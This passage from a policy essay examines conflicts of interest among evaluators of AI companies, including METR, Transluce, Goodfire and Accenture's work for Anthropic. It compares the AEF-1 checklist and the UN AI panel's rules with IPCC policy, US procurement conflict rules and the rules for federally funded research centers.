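| Past consulting | A co-author of a report by the evaluator Transluce, which covered OpenAI's GPT-4o, had consulted for OpenAI | The co-author's website and OpenAI's list of contributors to its GPT-4o report |
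| Recent employment | A contributor to a METR report that covered OpenAI had previously left OpenAI | The contributor's website |
| Competitor's stake | Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI, took an investment from Anthropic in 2025 | Goodfire's funding announcement |

The table makes METR look better on the first example than the criticism suggests, because METR disclosed the job talks even though the checklist question did not cover them. But readers could do little with that disclosure except trust the report less. A recusal rule would have taken the person off the assessment. US criminal law already generally bars federal employees from taking part in matters that affect the finances of an organization with which they are negotiating a job. It also covers many professors who sit on federal advisory committees.

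The METR report in the third example did not include the contributor's earlier job in its AEF-1 checklist because of how the question is worded, so the fault is more in the standard than in METR's answer.

The Goodfire case is less clear because AEF-1 bars control by the company under evaluation but does not expressly bar control by a competitor, which might gain from a harsh report. Bak-Coleman accepts that the announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the people who write their treatment guidelines. A panelist with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

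Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps on family and donors with a hypothetical founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and opens an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. The father also invested in the company. No specific question in AEF-1's checklist would cover the sister's shares or the father's, though an honest evaluator might report them under the general duty to disclose.

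Donors are the harder problem. METR says it runs on donations and names many of its supporters, but readers would have to find out for themselves what those supporters own. Some of the money comes through pooled funds, which makes that harder. Anyone rich enough to fund an evaluator probably owns some shares in AI companies, so banning all such holdings would leave few donors. A workable rule might require evaluators to name any large donor whose stake in a company they assess is above some threshold. Bak-Coleman expects the objection that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He replies that the public must be able to trust the arrangement without knowing anyone's intentions.

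Friendship is even harder to regulate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to recuse themselves. That may be right, but people who understand advanced AI models form a small community, and a strict rule on friendship could exclude most of them.

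A checklist cannot remove an evaluator's wish to be invited back when the company controls future access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as a feature of the whole arrangement, not only of the evaluator, and recommends written multi-year terms that cover renewal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators so they do not become too familiar with the company. Rotation alone is unlikely to be enough, since pollution auditors in Gujarat had to leave a plant after three years and still filed false reports.

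### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also stated that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

The terms on publication changed within weeks. METR had agreed before the announcement to review part of an Anthropic risk report, and it published the review on October 20. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions. METR made minor edits after feedback from the company but changed none of its conclusions.

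The more detailed assessment that followed on November 5 had better terms but was less complete. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers about the redactions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other AI developers move faster.

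METR was open about this and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This was an improvement on the Australian agency's veto on disclosure. But while closer access gave METR more evidence to work with, it also made METR's judgment harder for outsiders to check. They have to take METR's word for how well the evidence supports its conclusions.

Anthropic's other arrangements fit the forum's conditions less well. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. In December 2025, the two companies announced a multi-year partnership to sell Anthropic's models to Accenture's clients. That looks like the "other significant commercial business" the forum's letter would rule out. An agency that hired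 a university to evaluate a supplier would have the same problem if the university's medical school sold that supplier's software to hospitals.

### The United Nations' AI panel

Academics who advise governments face similar questions about donors. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its 40 members, many of them professors, serve three-year terms in a personal capacity.

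The resolution that created the panel relies mainly on disclosure. Members have to declare financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The resolution also bars UN employees from serving and allows no more than two members to share a nationality or an affiliation.

Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported on September 25 that the AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies the panel assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

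A tie to a donor is weaker than a job at an AI company, and the rules call for members to declare conflicts. But the rule on affiliations would not reveal ties to a donor. If one foundation paid for the labs of ten members at ten universities, the panel would count ten separate affiliations.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarizes climate science for governments, has a stronger policy. Since 2011, it has generally excluded authors who cannot resolve a conflict of interest. It makes exceptions for experts who can contribute something unique, if it can manage the conflict and discloses it publicly. The UN's AI panel could adopt a version of this policy that requires members to recuse themselves from chapters on companies in which their main donor has a large stake.

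### US rules for organizations that hold contracts

Most of these rules deal with individuals. US procurement law also covers conflicts that belong to an organization, and it applies to nonprofit contractors, including universities. GAO, which also rules on disputes over federal contracts, sorts these conflicts into three types:

- **Unequal access to information.** A contractor learns something through one contract that gives it an unfair advantage in winning another. For example, a university lab might see several companies' confidential accuracy figures while helping the Labor Department test fraud detectors, and then bid to build a detector itself.
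- **Biased ground rules.** A contractor helps write the requirements for a purchase it could then win. A university might draft the specifications for a federal benefits chatbot and, even without meaning to, require features that only its own software has.
- **Impaired objectivity.** A contractor has to judge its own work or interests. The clearest example is a university that a federal agency hires to evaluate a risk score built by the university's own social work department.

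The remedy depends on the type of conflict. A university can often deal with unequal access to information by separating the lab that saw the confidential figures from the one that wants to bid. Separating the labs does not fix impaired objectivity, because the whole university has the interest, whichever professor writes the report. GAO has repeatedly treated such separation as nearly irrelevant to impaired objectivity. The usual solutions are to give the work to somebody else or have an independent subcontractor do the conflicted part.

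These rules are much stronger than a disclosure form because the agency has to identify and address significant conflicts before it awards the contract. A losing bidder can also challenge the award. But under the long-standing text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the head of an agency could waive the rules when applying them was not in the government's interest.

A law passed in December 2022 told regulators to define organizational conflicts more clearly in the regulation and add examples. It followed an outcry over the consulting firm McKinsey, which had advised the FDA while working for opioid makers. In April 2025, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the whole regulation, and agencies began using the new wording through temporary exceptions before completing formal rules. A university should therefore rely on the clauses in its own contract rather than an older copy of the regulation.

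The rules also leave out much of the work universities do on government AI. They cover only federal contracts, so Allegheny County did not have to follow them when it chose who would build and evaluate its screening tool. They do not cover federal grants. Grant rules require recipients to disclose potential conflicts of interest to the agency, so a university may be barred from doing work under a contract but only have to disclose the conflict when it does similar work under a grant.

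### Research centers that universities run for the government

Some universities have a much closer relationship with the government than ordinary contractors do. They run federally funded research and development centers, which do long-term work that neither agency staff nor ordinary contractors can do as well. Two of these centers, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, work on AI for the military.

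Because these centers can see sensitive government data and other companies' trade secrets, the regulation has long required them to operate in the public interest "with objectivity and independence", be free of organizational conflicts of interest, and fully disclose their affairs to their sponsoring agency. They may not use their privileged access to compete with private companies, and they generally cannot bid against those companies for other federal work. The sponsor must review the need for each center at least every five years.

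The rules keep a center independent of industry, which makes it close to ideal for judging a company's product. If the Pentagon asks the Software Engineering Institute whether a contractor's AI is reliable, the institute has seen the technical details and has no rival product to sell. The rules are much less useful when the Pentagon's own decisions are in question. The institute makes its disclosures to the Pentagon, its sponsor, rather than to the public, and it depends on the Pentagon for most of its funding and for its next five-year review. A legislature that wanted to know whether the Pentagon should have bought the AI would therefore need to ask someone else.
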